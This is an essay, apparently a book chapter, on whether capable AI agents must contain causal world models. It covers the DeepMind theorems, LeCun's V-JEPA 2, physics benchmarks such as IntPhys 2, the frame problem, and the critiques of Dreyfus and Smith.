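Richens and Everitt illustrate the setting with two diseases, X and Y, which doctors can treat but cannot observe directly. A doctor decides whether to prescribe a painkiller. The following numbers are invented. In patients without X, the painkiller does 3 units of good if they have Y and 1 unit of harm if they don't. We want to find out, from the doctor's decisions alone, what share of patients would have Y if everyone were cured of X. Call this share p. The expected benefit of prescribing to patients cured of X is

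3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

If the doctor prescribes, we learn only that p is probably above a quarter. To learn more, we change the population. With probability q we cure a patient of X alone, and otherwise we cure the patient of both diseases. The painkiller does 1 unit of harm to anyone cured of both, so the expected benefit is now

q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

This is zero when q = 1/(4p). As we lower q from 1, a good doctor keeps prescribing until q reaches that value. If she stops at q = 0.625, p must be 0.4.

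We can then repeat the procedure with a hypothetical intervention that gives everyone X. If that raises the share with Y to 0.8, X is a cause of Y. If X makes no difference to Y, we can test whether Y causes X. We never ask the doctor what she believes about the two diseases, and she may never have put it into words. A doctor with some regret might stop prescribing slightly too early or too late, which produces the errors in Theorem 2.

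Richens and Everitt tried a version of this on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and an arrow between them in one direction or the other. Even when they allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in value between its two options, they could recover the arrow's direction from its decisions in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent was a formula that chose at random whenever the regret bound allowed a mistake and otherwise picked the best option, so the simulation tests the method of reconstruction and is not evidence that any trained network decides this well.

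The theorems also imply a limit on training. Suppose a program has unlimited records of two correlated variables and no other information. The records are consistent with either variable causing the other. If some method could use them to produce an agent that adapts to every local intervention, the agent's decisions would reveal which variable is the cause, but the records don't contain that information. So the agent will fail after some changes unless its training includes something more, such as interventions or an assumption that happens to be right. Pearl could accept this argument. Richens and Everitt agree with him that a robust machine needs a causal model, and disagree only with the idea that somebody has to build one in.

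### Agents that pursue long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do act on their environment. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent always sees the current state in full. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with some probability. A table of these probabilities is a world model, since it can be used to simulate the results of any plan.

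The agent receives goals that consist of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine itself or find an engineer. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance, where d is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

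The proof again relies on finding where the agent's choice flips. In a simple example, a button opens a door 70% of the time. A robot must raise one arm and then press the button ten times. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. With k = 6, a perfect robot raises its right arm, because the chance of seven or more openings is 65%. With k = 7, it raises its left, because the chance of seven or fewer is 62%. The flip at k = 7 gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7, for the probability that the button opens the door. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might flip at six or eight instead, which would give 0.6 or 0.8.

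With more presses the estimate improves. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, when n = 51, and at most √(0.5/450), or about 0.033, when n = 501. These depths correspond to 25 and 250 tries at the transition, because each try takes two steps (getting into position and seeing the result) and the choice at the start takes one.

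The formula applies to bad agents too. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (d = 0.9) must still encode P to within 0.033 if it maintains that success rate to a depth of 4,501. The bound is weak for rare events, which are often the accidents that worry people in safety work. For P = 0.001, n = 501 and d = 0.1, the bound is about 0.002, or twice P, so an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible and still meet every condition of the theorem.

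Agents that care only about the next step escape entirely. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants. If one button opens the door 90% of the time and another 80%, it presses the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 2% and 1%. Its choices rank the actions but never compare any of them with a fixed standard. If both buttons work equally well, its choice reveals nothing at all. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of P from an agent that is optimal in this short-sighted way. The longer goals supply the missing standard, because the examiner chooses k. (The doctor in the earlier example also made just one decision, but there the examiner could vary q.)

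To test the extraction method, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour in it. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Encouragingly, the method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main condition. However, these agents were built to learn a table of transition probabilities and plan with it, so the experiment recovered a model already known to be there. It would be more interesting to test the method on an agent whose designers had not included one.

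### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random, sees everything, and stays within its failure rate on every goal. Few real systems satisfy any of these conditions. Two papers from 2026 relax them.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent cannot avoid encoding a world model by randomising, as long as its failure rate is below one half. The reason for the limit is easy to see in the door example. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise succeeds half the time whatever k is, and no agent can succeed more than all of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate never exceeds one half even though it knows nothing about the button. Below that limit the guarantee holds but is looser. For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the two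 formulas give these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | Tries at the transition | Agent that never randomises | Agent that may randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.105 | 0.189 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Cifuentes also proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals, each with only two alternatives, and extends the theorem to environments the agent only partly observes.

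*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case requirement with an average one. The agent may fail badly at some goals if it does well on average over a specified set of them, and it may randomise. This standard is more realistic, and an experimenter could check it. The conclusion is weaker, because the guarantee covers only the average error and the agent could still be badly wrong about particular transitions. Part of the permitted error also does not shrink as the goals get deeper. With an average failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the average error never falls below 0.1, however deep the goals are.

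When some states are hidden, good performance no longer determines the underlying transition probabilities. If the robot can't see whether the door is locked, the chance that the button works is a weighted average of the chances for locked and unlocked doors, and different combinations can produce the same average. Suppose that two histories have led to the same view of the same door, but in one of them the robot heard the lock click. Nayebi proves that if the robot's tasks include bets that depend on this difference, it cannot do well unless its memory keeps the two histories apart. This is a much more modest result than recovering the lock's mechanism, and it depends on the agent's tasks, since a robot that never has to bet on the door can forget the click without doing worse.

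The same paper argues that an agent whose tasks come from several regimes, such as a safe building and a dangerous one, must keep track of which regime it is in. It compares the variables that track the regime to the functional building blocks of emotion. A note in memory that reads "dangerous building" would also meet the mathematical requirement, so the comparison with emotion needs separate support.

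### Learning to experiment from text

None of these theorems establishes how an agent would acquire its model, or whether training on text could be enough. Pearl conceded in 2023 that text can pass on causal facts that other people discovered. Text can also pass on the method they used.

Lampinen and colleagues (2023) argued for this view in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*. They trained agents to imitate records of an expert who experimented with a system to find out what affected what, then used the findings to reach a goal. The agents never intervened during training, but when they could intervene afterwards, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. Language models could also apply an experimental strategy to new cases when the prompt included a few worked examples with explanations.

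The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because the agent gets its information about the new system by intervening in it. From the records, the agent learns a strategy, something like "change one thing at a time and see what happens". The result therefore depends on the agent being able to act. A language model that can only answer questions might describe the right experiment but be unable to predict the outcome.

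Both DeepMind papers require the agent to make the right decision without practice, which complicates the claim that capable agents must have learned a causal model. An agent that starts out knowing only how to experiment would do badly under that requirement, but it might do very well after an hour of trying things out. It would then have a model of its new surroundings, but one it had learned there. This seems the more plausible kind of competence for an open-ended world, since nobody can learn the transition probabilities of every workplace in advance. Richens and colleagues themselves conclude that where an accurate model is unattainable, agents will have to do some of their learning while carrying out their tasks.

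Pietsch compares training on text with the experimental method, which gives another reason to think that text may suffice. He calls the process variational induction. It belongs to the tradition of John Stuart Mill, who proposed that we find causes by comparing cases that differ in one circumstance and seeing whether the outcome differs too. This is stricter than counting how often two things occur together.

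However, the outcomes here are words. Comparing sentences can show that "unplugged" makes "the lamp went out" more likely to follow. Whether this amounts to learning about lamps depends on how accurately writers report what lamps do. Predicting text fits the setting of Richens and Everitt's theorems because the prediction does not change the text it is scored against. A system that could predict what people would write after any local change to the world must have learned the causes behind their writing. But ordinary training only scores predictions of text that people have already written, in the world as it was.

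### A model in the choices or in the machinery

The theorems infer a causal model from an agent's competence, so their usefulness depends on the evidence that the agent is competent. Richens and Everitt's condition requires good decisions under local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. A medical program would have to decide well after any disease was cured, any side effect appeared, or any mixture of such changes occurred. A high score on a fixed set of cases is far too little evidence of that, and experiments would have to determine whether current systems are that competent in any domain. An agent that handles a smaller set of changes probably encodes part of the causal graph, as Richens and Everitt expect, but they do not work out which part.

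If an agent did pass, the theorems would show that someone could compute a model from its choices, but not that the agent uses one. Similarly, someone could work out the length of the lunar month from a harbour's tide table, but people can use the table without knowing that the moon affects the tides. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

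How much this matters depends on how many goals the agent can handle. According to Nayebi, the number of test goals required by the 2025 proof grows in proportion to the depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For an environment like the experimental one, with 20 states, 5 actions and about 50 tries per transition, this comes to something like 100,000 goals. A list of the right first action for each goal would fit on a phone, and an accurate world model could be extracted from it, but the list would be useless for any other goal. No list could cover all possible goals, because their number grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. A system that handled them all would have to compute its answers, most obviously by consulting a model. That is a sensible guess about engineering rather than part of the theorem, and studies of the system's internal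 representations could confirm it.

A model of transitions also leaves many causal questions open. Suppose pressing a button usually turns on a lamp and a buzzer at the same moment, and sometimes turns on neither. The lamp's current may trigger the buzzer, or the buzzer's may trigger the lamp. The transition probabilities are the same either way, and an agent that only needs to produce light or noise can plan without knowing which is true. But it can't predict whether the buzzer will still work if somebody removes the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude from cases like this that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

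Counterfactuals are harder still to learn. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities do not, in general, determine them, much as a drug trial could not show what would have happened to one patient under a different treatment. So an agent could meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem and still have no basis for telling another robot that a different button would have opened the door, which is close to what Pearl hoped robots would say.

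The roboticist Rodney Brooks would have disagreed with this view. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues summarise him as holding that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without the agent learning explicit representations of the world. For example, a robot crossing a room does not need a stored map of the chairs if it can see where they are.

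The 2025 paper presents its theorem as an answer to Brooks, and for some tasks it is a good one. A robot can't tell how often a button works by looking at it, so if it has to bet on the next ten presses before trying any, it must already know. But if it may press the button a few times before it bets, it can learn much of what it needs from the door. Brooks was also writing about what designers should build into a machine. A large enough collection of reflexes could pass Richens and colleagues' tests, and it would then contain a world model in their sense but nothing that Brooks would have called a representation.

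## The view that causes must be learned by perceiving and acting

Brooks wanted robots to look at the world instead of consulting a stored model of it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, agrees that intelligence starts with perception and action. But he thinks a machine also needs a world model, and that text is a poor source for one. When his company, AMI Labs, launched its website, it declared, "Real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world" (quoted in Quartz). In a lecture reported by Fortune (2026), he called systems that manipulate language "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

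The idea of a world model goes back to a 1943 book by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. According to Mint, Craik suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world and test ideas on it before trying them in reality. An animal without one could flinch from pain or reach for food, but it couldn't plan. People who accept this still disagree about where the model comes from.

### What text leaves out

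Writers tend to leave out what their readers already know from experience. A recipe gives the number of eggs but not how hard to tap them against the bowl. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun gives the example of gravity. He says most six-month-olds have not worked out that every object falls, but ten-month-olds have, and in between they throw toys off their highchairs and watch them land. A helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall.

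LeCun hopes that machines can learn in a similar way. A system that gets good at predicting video should learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently of each other. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, also doubts that language is enough, but he has less faith in prediction. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he argues that brains learn so much from so little because they can model the world from the start. Mice can move their bodies and handle objects without language, and their brains are about a thousandth the size of ours.

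Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a more general argument. They define "form" as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" as the relation between those marks and something outside language. They conclude that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning, because it never observes that relation. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It does well with small talk. But when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is.

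The octopus cannot connect the word "stick" to sticks, and it doesn't know what sticks can do to bears. If Bender and Koller are right about meaning, no amount of eavesdropping would fix the first problem. But if the islanders had spent years discussing weapons, including the ones that failed, the octopus might learn enough about sticks to give excellent advice without ever encountering one. The argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a system trained on text understands its words than against the claim that such a system can learn which actions have which effects. It also applies less directly to many current language models, which train on images as well as text.

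### A cup near the edge of a table

LeCun describes a world model as "state, action, next state". Suppose a robot has to clear a table with a cup near the edge.

The robot first estimates from the camera image that the cup is about 4 cm from the edge and probably empty. It then predicts what each available action would do and assigns a penalty to each outcome: 100 for a broken cup, 10 for a cup still near the edge, and 0 for a cup out of danger.

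| Action | Predicted outcome | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Cup stays near the edge | 10 |
| Reach round and push it inward | 95% out of danger, 5% knocked off | 5 |
| Grip the rim and lift | 98% out of danger, 2% dropped | 2 |

The robot chooses to lift, but carries out only the first small movement before looking again. If the cup has risen less than predicted, it may be full. The robot revises its estimate of the state, recalculates the table and continues, perhaps more slowly. If cups that are certainly empty keep slipping, the model's predictions about rims and fingers are wrong, and further training has to correct them.

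LeCun calls a model unconditional if it only forecasts what will happen next. Such a model might correctly predict that the cup will probably stay where it is, but that wouldn't help the robot choose between pushing and lifting it.

### Predicting pixels or features

LeCun considers it a mistake for a system to make these predictions by generating the next image in full. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail in a frame is also unpredictable and useless. A robot deciding how to lift a cup does not need to know how a curtain in the background will ripple.

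His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each piece of video into a list of numbers (its features). Another, the predictor, uses the features of the visible parts of a video to predict the features of parts that the researchers have hidden. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

| P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

where x is the video with parts missing, y is the complete video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The copy is there to prevent a kind of cheating. An encoder that gave the same numbers for every video would make prediction perfect and worthless, which researchers call collapse. Training therefore does not adjust E′ directly to make the targets easier. Its weights follow a running average of the encoder's.

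In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained such a system on more than a million hours of internet video. They acknowledge that the predictions at this stage do not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions. So they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. This predictor receives the current image, the arm's position and a movement, and predicts the features of the next image.

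The system plans from a picture of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. It samples hundreds of possible movements and predicts the result of each, then samples again around the best ones. After ten rounds, it makes the movement that should bring the features closest to those of the goal. Then it looks again and repeats the process.

Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded actions without planning, and, in one lab, with Cosmos, which plans by generating video. Each task had ten trials per lab.

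| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

These are impressive results for a robot in an unfamiliar lab, but they come from few trials. The system apparently succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, which is odd, because placing a cup requires grasping it. The comparison with Cosmos also mixes the quality of the predictions with their speed. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose an action using 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds with 800. Speed is an advantage in a robot, but the comparison doesn't show which system would choose better with equal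 numbers of samples.

The experimenters also did some of the planning for the pick-and-place tasks by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages, the first showing the object in the gripper. They had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The system's prediction errors build up over many steps, so it is still far from being able to clear a table by itself.

### Generators and planners

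People also use "world model" for systems that generate places to explore. Google's Project Genie turns a picture or a short description into a scene that a user can walk around in. It predicts what the user will see after each movement, but it has no goal and doesn't choose the movements. Mint reports that it runs for at most 60 seconds before the scenes start to degrade, and that this kind of model doesn't represent anything outside the picture. If a broken freezer at the back of a shop is making the fish rot, a model given only a picture of the fish counter can't identify the freezer as the cause.

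An agent that practises in such a scene could learn to plan there. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing it, then improved its decisions by trial and error inside the model. It managed to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a world that is different in every game. 蒋 (2026) describes this work in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese version of the English article *Could a new approach to AI finally deliver artificial general intelligence?*. (The original appears to be by Daniel Cossins of New Scientist, judging by a remark of Tenenbaum's that MIT News also quotes.)

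蒋's article describes this as success without any demonstrations, which can't be quite right if the recordings showed people playing. The article also makes the choice between pixels and features less clear-cut, because Danijar Hafner, who led the project, says that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but predicts in an abstract space. He and LeCun disagree mainly about how much detail training should encourage a system to discard.

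### Tests of physical understanding

*IntPhys 2*, a benchmark from LeCun's former colleagues at Meta, tests whether systems detect physically impossible events. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) used a video-game engine to make 1,416 short videos in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or continues straight. Continuing straight is possible only without the obstacle, and changing course only with it, so a system cannot pass by always judging the same motion impossible. Other videos test whether systems detect when objects fail to persist out of sight, keep their shape or move continuously.

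Three people rated each video for plausibility, and the researchers took the majority judgment. They asked language models that accept video whether the events were possible. For systems that predict video, they measured surprise by prediction error, which should be larger when something impossible happens. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
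|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| V-JEPA (its predecessor) | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| Cosmos | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |

The last column shows scores on an older benchmark with simpler scenes. V-JEPA nearly solved that benchmark but did little better than chance on the new one, which has realistic scenes and a moving camera. Limited memory may be part of the reason, since these systems process only a few dozen frames at a time and the new videos hide objects for longer. That would also help explain why V-JEPA 2 can move a cup that stays in view but fails to detect when one vanishes behind a screen.

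The systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the comparison is awkward for LeCun, because V-JEPA 2 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by only about one video out of 344 on the held-out set. If prediction from video teaches physics better than the mostly verbal training of a language model, this test did not detect it. The test also involved no actions, so it cannot show whether acting helps.

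Tenenbaum prefers to test whether a system can predict what will happen next. He cites a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which language models with vision could name the colours of the blocks in a stack but struggled to match people's judgments of whether the stack would fall. An older program by Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick matches those judgments well. It reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates what happens next with a rough physics engine, like the ones in video games. It can also estimate whether bumping the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones, without having been trained on that question.

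Tenenbaum and his colleagues then replaced the picture with a verbal description, such as "a tall stack of red blocks", and had a language model write the simulation from it. The results predicted people's judgments almost as well as the picture-based version had. This is good evidence that simulating a scene helps, but poor evidence that a system must perceive the scene, because the language model was given only words and people had written the physics engine.

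### Watching, acting and reading

The causal hierarchy theorem applies to video as much as to hospital records. People open umbrellas when it starts to drizzle, so a system that watches enough street scenes will learn to expect a downpour soon afterwards, even though opening umbrellas does not cause rain. Video records the order of events well, but that order is misleading here because the umbrellas come before the downpour.

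Video still contains a lot of causal information. It shows people pushing, cutting and dropping things, often in circumstances so varied that no confounder could plausibly explain the results. LeCun points out that astronomers learned to predict the motions of planets they could not move. But they relied on assumptions about how bodies move, and a system that learns from video needs assumptions too.

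A recording that includes actions should be better than video alone. Lrytas' *Artėja DI revoliucija* (2026), a Lithuanian account of an article in Live Science, gives the example of a person opening a door. Video doesn't show how much force the person used on the handle, so a robot would also need a record of the movement and the force. That record still does not remove confounding, because the person had reasons for acting that way.

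Suppose people teach a robot to carry paper cups by remote control. Half the cups are full and half are empty. The operators can see inside the cups, but the robot's camera can't. The operators grip 90% of the full cups gently and 90% of the empty ones firmly. A full cup spills 20% of the time if the grip is gentle and 40% if it is firm, and an empty cup never spills. In the recordings, gentle grips lead to spills 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2) and firm grips only 4% (0.1 × 0.4). A robot that chooses its grip from these figures will grip every cup firmly and spill 20% of them. If it gripped every cup gently, it would spill 10%.

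The designers can fix this by moving the camera so that it sees inside the cups, by having the operators choose their grip at random for a while, or by letting the robot experiment for itself. The problem probably affects V-JEPA 2 only a little, because over a quarter of a second the arm's position depends mostly on how it is moving and hardly at all on why. A different weakness of V-JEPA 2 is that Assran and colleagues calculated each "action" from how far the arm had moved between frames, not from the command it received. If an operator commanded the arm to push a heavy box and the box didn't budge, the recording would show almost no action, so the system couldn't learn from it that the command had failed.

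Text could help the robot with the paper cups, since someone has surely written that squeezing a full one makes it spill. Confounding is often handled more carefully in the reports of interventions that made Pearl reconsider his argument in 2023 than in a robot's recordings. Text is also the only practical source for much of what people know about causes, such as which pills prevent strokes, because people can't learn this by handling the pills.

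Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in 2023 and said that training a large language model amounts to "learning a world model". Mint describes an experiment from the same year with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves and found that its internal activity encoded the colour of the piece on each square. When they altered that activity, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. So a system can recover the state of a small world from descriptions of it. But Othello is an easy case because the moves completely determine the board. A description of someone carrying a cup leaves out almost everything about the cup, and a language model trained on New York taxi directions coped badly with detours, according to 蒋's article. Fei-Fei Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark", and her company, World Labs, builds three-dimensional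 world models.

### How the two kinds of training could be compared

None of the robot results compares learning from perception with learning from text, because V-JEPA 2, Octo and Cosmos all learned from images and robot data. A fair experiment would compare two systems of similar size, trained with similar amounts of compute, one mainly on text and the other mainly on video and recorded actions. Both would get the same camera, robot arm and short practice time. They would then predict the effects of actions on unfamiliar objects whose behaviour they could not look up, such as a cup with a weight hidden in one side.

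The view would gain a lot of support if the second system made better predictions after fewer attempts and more text did not remove the difference. The text-trained system should be allowed to write and run simulations, as in Tenenbaum's experiment. If simulations let it catch up, it had lacked a way to calculate the consequences of what it already knew.

Such an experiment would test perception and action together. To separate them, researchers could let one robot choose its own actions and give an identical robot a recording of everything the first one did and saw. If both learned equally well, the data would matter more than the acting. But the first robot can aim its experiments at its own mistakes. If it kept making wrong predictions about cups, it could push more cups, whereas the second would depend on the recording including enough of them.

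## The view that no fixed model captures context

Pearl, LeCun and the DeepMind researchers all think a machine needs a causal model, though they disagree about where it should come from. Some philosophers doubt that any fixed model could be enough. They argue that what matters in a situation depends on what else is going on and what people are trying to do, and that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.

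Suppose a woman asks an assistant to pick up her mother's prescription on the way home. The assistant has to select what is relevant, such as the pharmacy's closing time but not the colour of its door. It also has to fill in what she left unsaid, such as that her mother needs the pills tonight. If the bag has a stranger's name on it, the assistant should notice that someone has made a mistake and that "picking up a prescription" no longer describes the situation.

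### The frame problem

The best-known version of this worry, the frame problem, arose in 1969, when the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could work out the results of a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its location. If someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, we expect it to still be blue. But this doesn't follow from the rules, because they don't include the fact that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

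A programmer can add that rule, and another for painting and position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require nearly M × N extra rules. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need close to 100,000. A single default, that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it did, would be much simpler. Classical logic can't express this default, because it never lets new facts cancel a conclusion. The conclusion that a moved object kept its color has to be withdrawn if someone moved it into a pot of paint. Logicians have since developed systems that allow such exceptions, and have more or less solved this narrow form of the problem.

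A structural causal model also solves it, at least for the variables in the model, because any variable that an intervention does not affect keeps its value.

In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett uses the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, which he illustrates with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but did not work out that the bomb would come along.

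Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. When the bomb explodes, it has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

Besides working quickly, a program has to work out which facts are relevant. It can update the facts it expects to change and leave the rest alone, which researchers call the "sleeping dog" strategy. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard would update the cup's location, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot now has the wrong location for the spoon. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything a creature knows could turn out to be relevant to what it is doing, so no facts can safely be ruled out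 in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. It is still unclear how a system would work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to what is relevant in context. Human brains are presumably non-magical, so there must be some way to do this. People also misjudge what is relevant fairly often, so a machine need not be perfect to match them. Fodor accepted that people take shortcuts, but replied that this doesn't explain how they decide what to leave out.

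### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI Lab, was convinced that a few million facts about everyday objects would give a program common sense. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls thinking that the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant. Minsky proposed solving this by storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, along with the facts that normally matter in each.

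To use the description of a party, however, a program must first recognise that it is at one. It must pick out which facts about the room are signs of a party (the balloons, but perhaps not the crying toddler). If it does this using another stored description, it needs a way to choose that description too, and so on without end. Programmers avoided the regress by building "micro-worlds", artificial situations where they had fixed the few relevant features beforehand, but these methods never produced common sense. Dreyfus makes a similar complaint about Brooks's robots, which respond to a small set of fixed features and so never have to handle a change in what is relevant.

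In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay from the late 1980s, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus suggest that common sense may be a skill rather than a body of knowledge. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn to tell typical cases apart and respond to each without having any theory of liquids.

The regress is a serious problem for programs that recognise a situation by looking up a description of it. It is much less clear that it affects a neural network, which can learn to respond to a party without consulting a definition of one. The Dreyfus brothers recognised this, and thought the failure of hand-written rules had made neural networks a plausible approach again.

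### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, extends the criticism to neural networks in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He credits deep learning with preserving detail that is lost in hand-written symbols, such as the density and shape of a tumour. But he classifies both kinds of AI as "reckoning", the manipulation of representations a system receives as input, whereas judgment also involves asking whether those representations are faithful to the world.

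For example, if Smith seemed to see his coffee cup jump two inches into the air by itself, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had bumped the desk, that there was an earthquake, or that he was drunk.

A program could reproduce part of this with ordinary probabilities. Suppose someone jostles the desk during one glance in a thousand, and a cup leaps by itself during at most one in a trillion. If the two events would look the same, the jostled desk is at least a billion times more likely to be the explanation. But the program can only compare explanations that it has or can construct, and nobody could list every possible explanation. Smith concludes that neither a world model nor a causal model is enough to handle context, because "there is no total world model". He compares such a system to a child who lets a catastrophe happen and then protests that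 he did everything he was told.

Smith also thinks that a system with judgment must care about the truth and have something at stake, but he gives less support for this separate claim. A bored bookkeeper can still notice that an invoice makes no sense. Smith could reply that she must care at least a little about getting the accounts right, but then he would need to explain why a system trained to get them right could not do the same.

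### Choosing the variables

A causal graph can only include the variables that somebody, or something, chose to put in it. R1's plan fits a very small graph:

Wagon's position → Battery's position

In a graph that omits the bomb, setting the wagon's position to "outside" puts the battery outside, as intended. When the bomb is added, the wagon's position also determines the bomb's position, and the positions of the bomb and the battery together determine whether the battery survives. The same intervention now destroys the battery. The calculation is correct in both graphs, and nothing in the first one indicates that the bomb is missing.

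Someone also has to decide what each variable means. In the drug example, "recovery" could mean leaving hospital alive or being well enough to work. A drug that saves lives but leaves many survivors weak could raise the share of patients who leave hospital alive while lowering the share of survivors who are well enough to work. Either definition can be right, depending on why someone is asking. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that whenever people break everyday situations into elements, the elements they pick already reflect their purposes.

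Fodor defines every particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. Turning on the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged fails. People exclude such properties without thinking about it, but it is hard to state the principle they are using.

A defender of causal models can reply that a machine could draw a new graph for each problem and add variables when its predictions fail. This seems right, and it answers the objection to a *fixed* model. But whatever draws the graph must then judge relevance well, and the rules for calculating with graphs do not provide that skill. Wu and Yu's proposal that language models could suggest the graphs therefore depends on how well language models judge relevance.

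### The common sense in language models

For decades, AI systems were bad at common sense. In 2012 Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. They expected that a program would need to know something about trophies and suitcases to answer. By 2019, language models with extra training were getting about 90% of these questions right. In another test, HellaSwag, the system chooses which of four endings fits a description of an everyday scene. The best systems got fewer than half of its questions right in 2019, but OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023, about the same as people. Tests like these no longer distinguish leading models from people.

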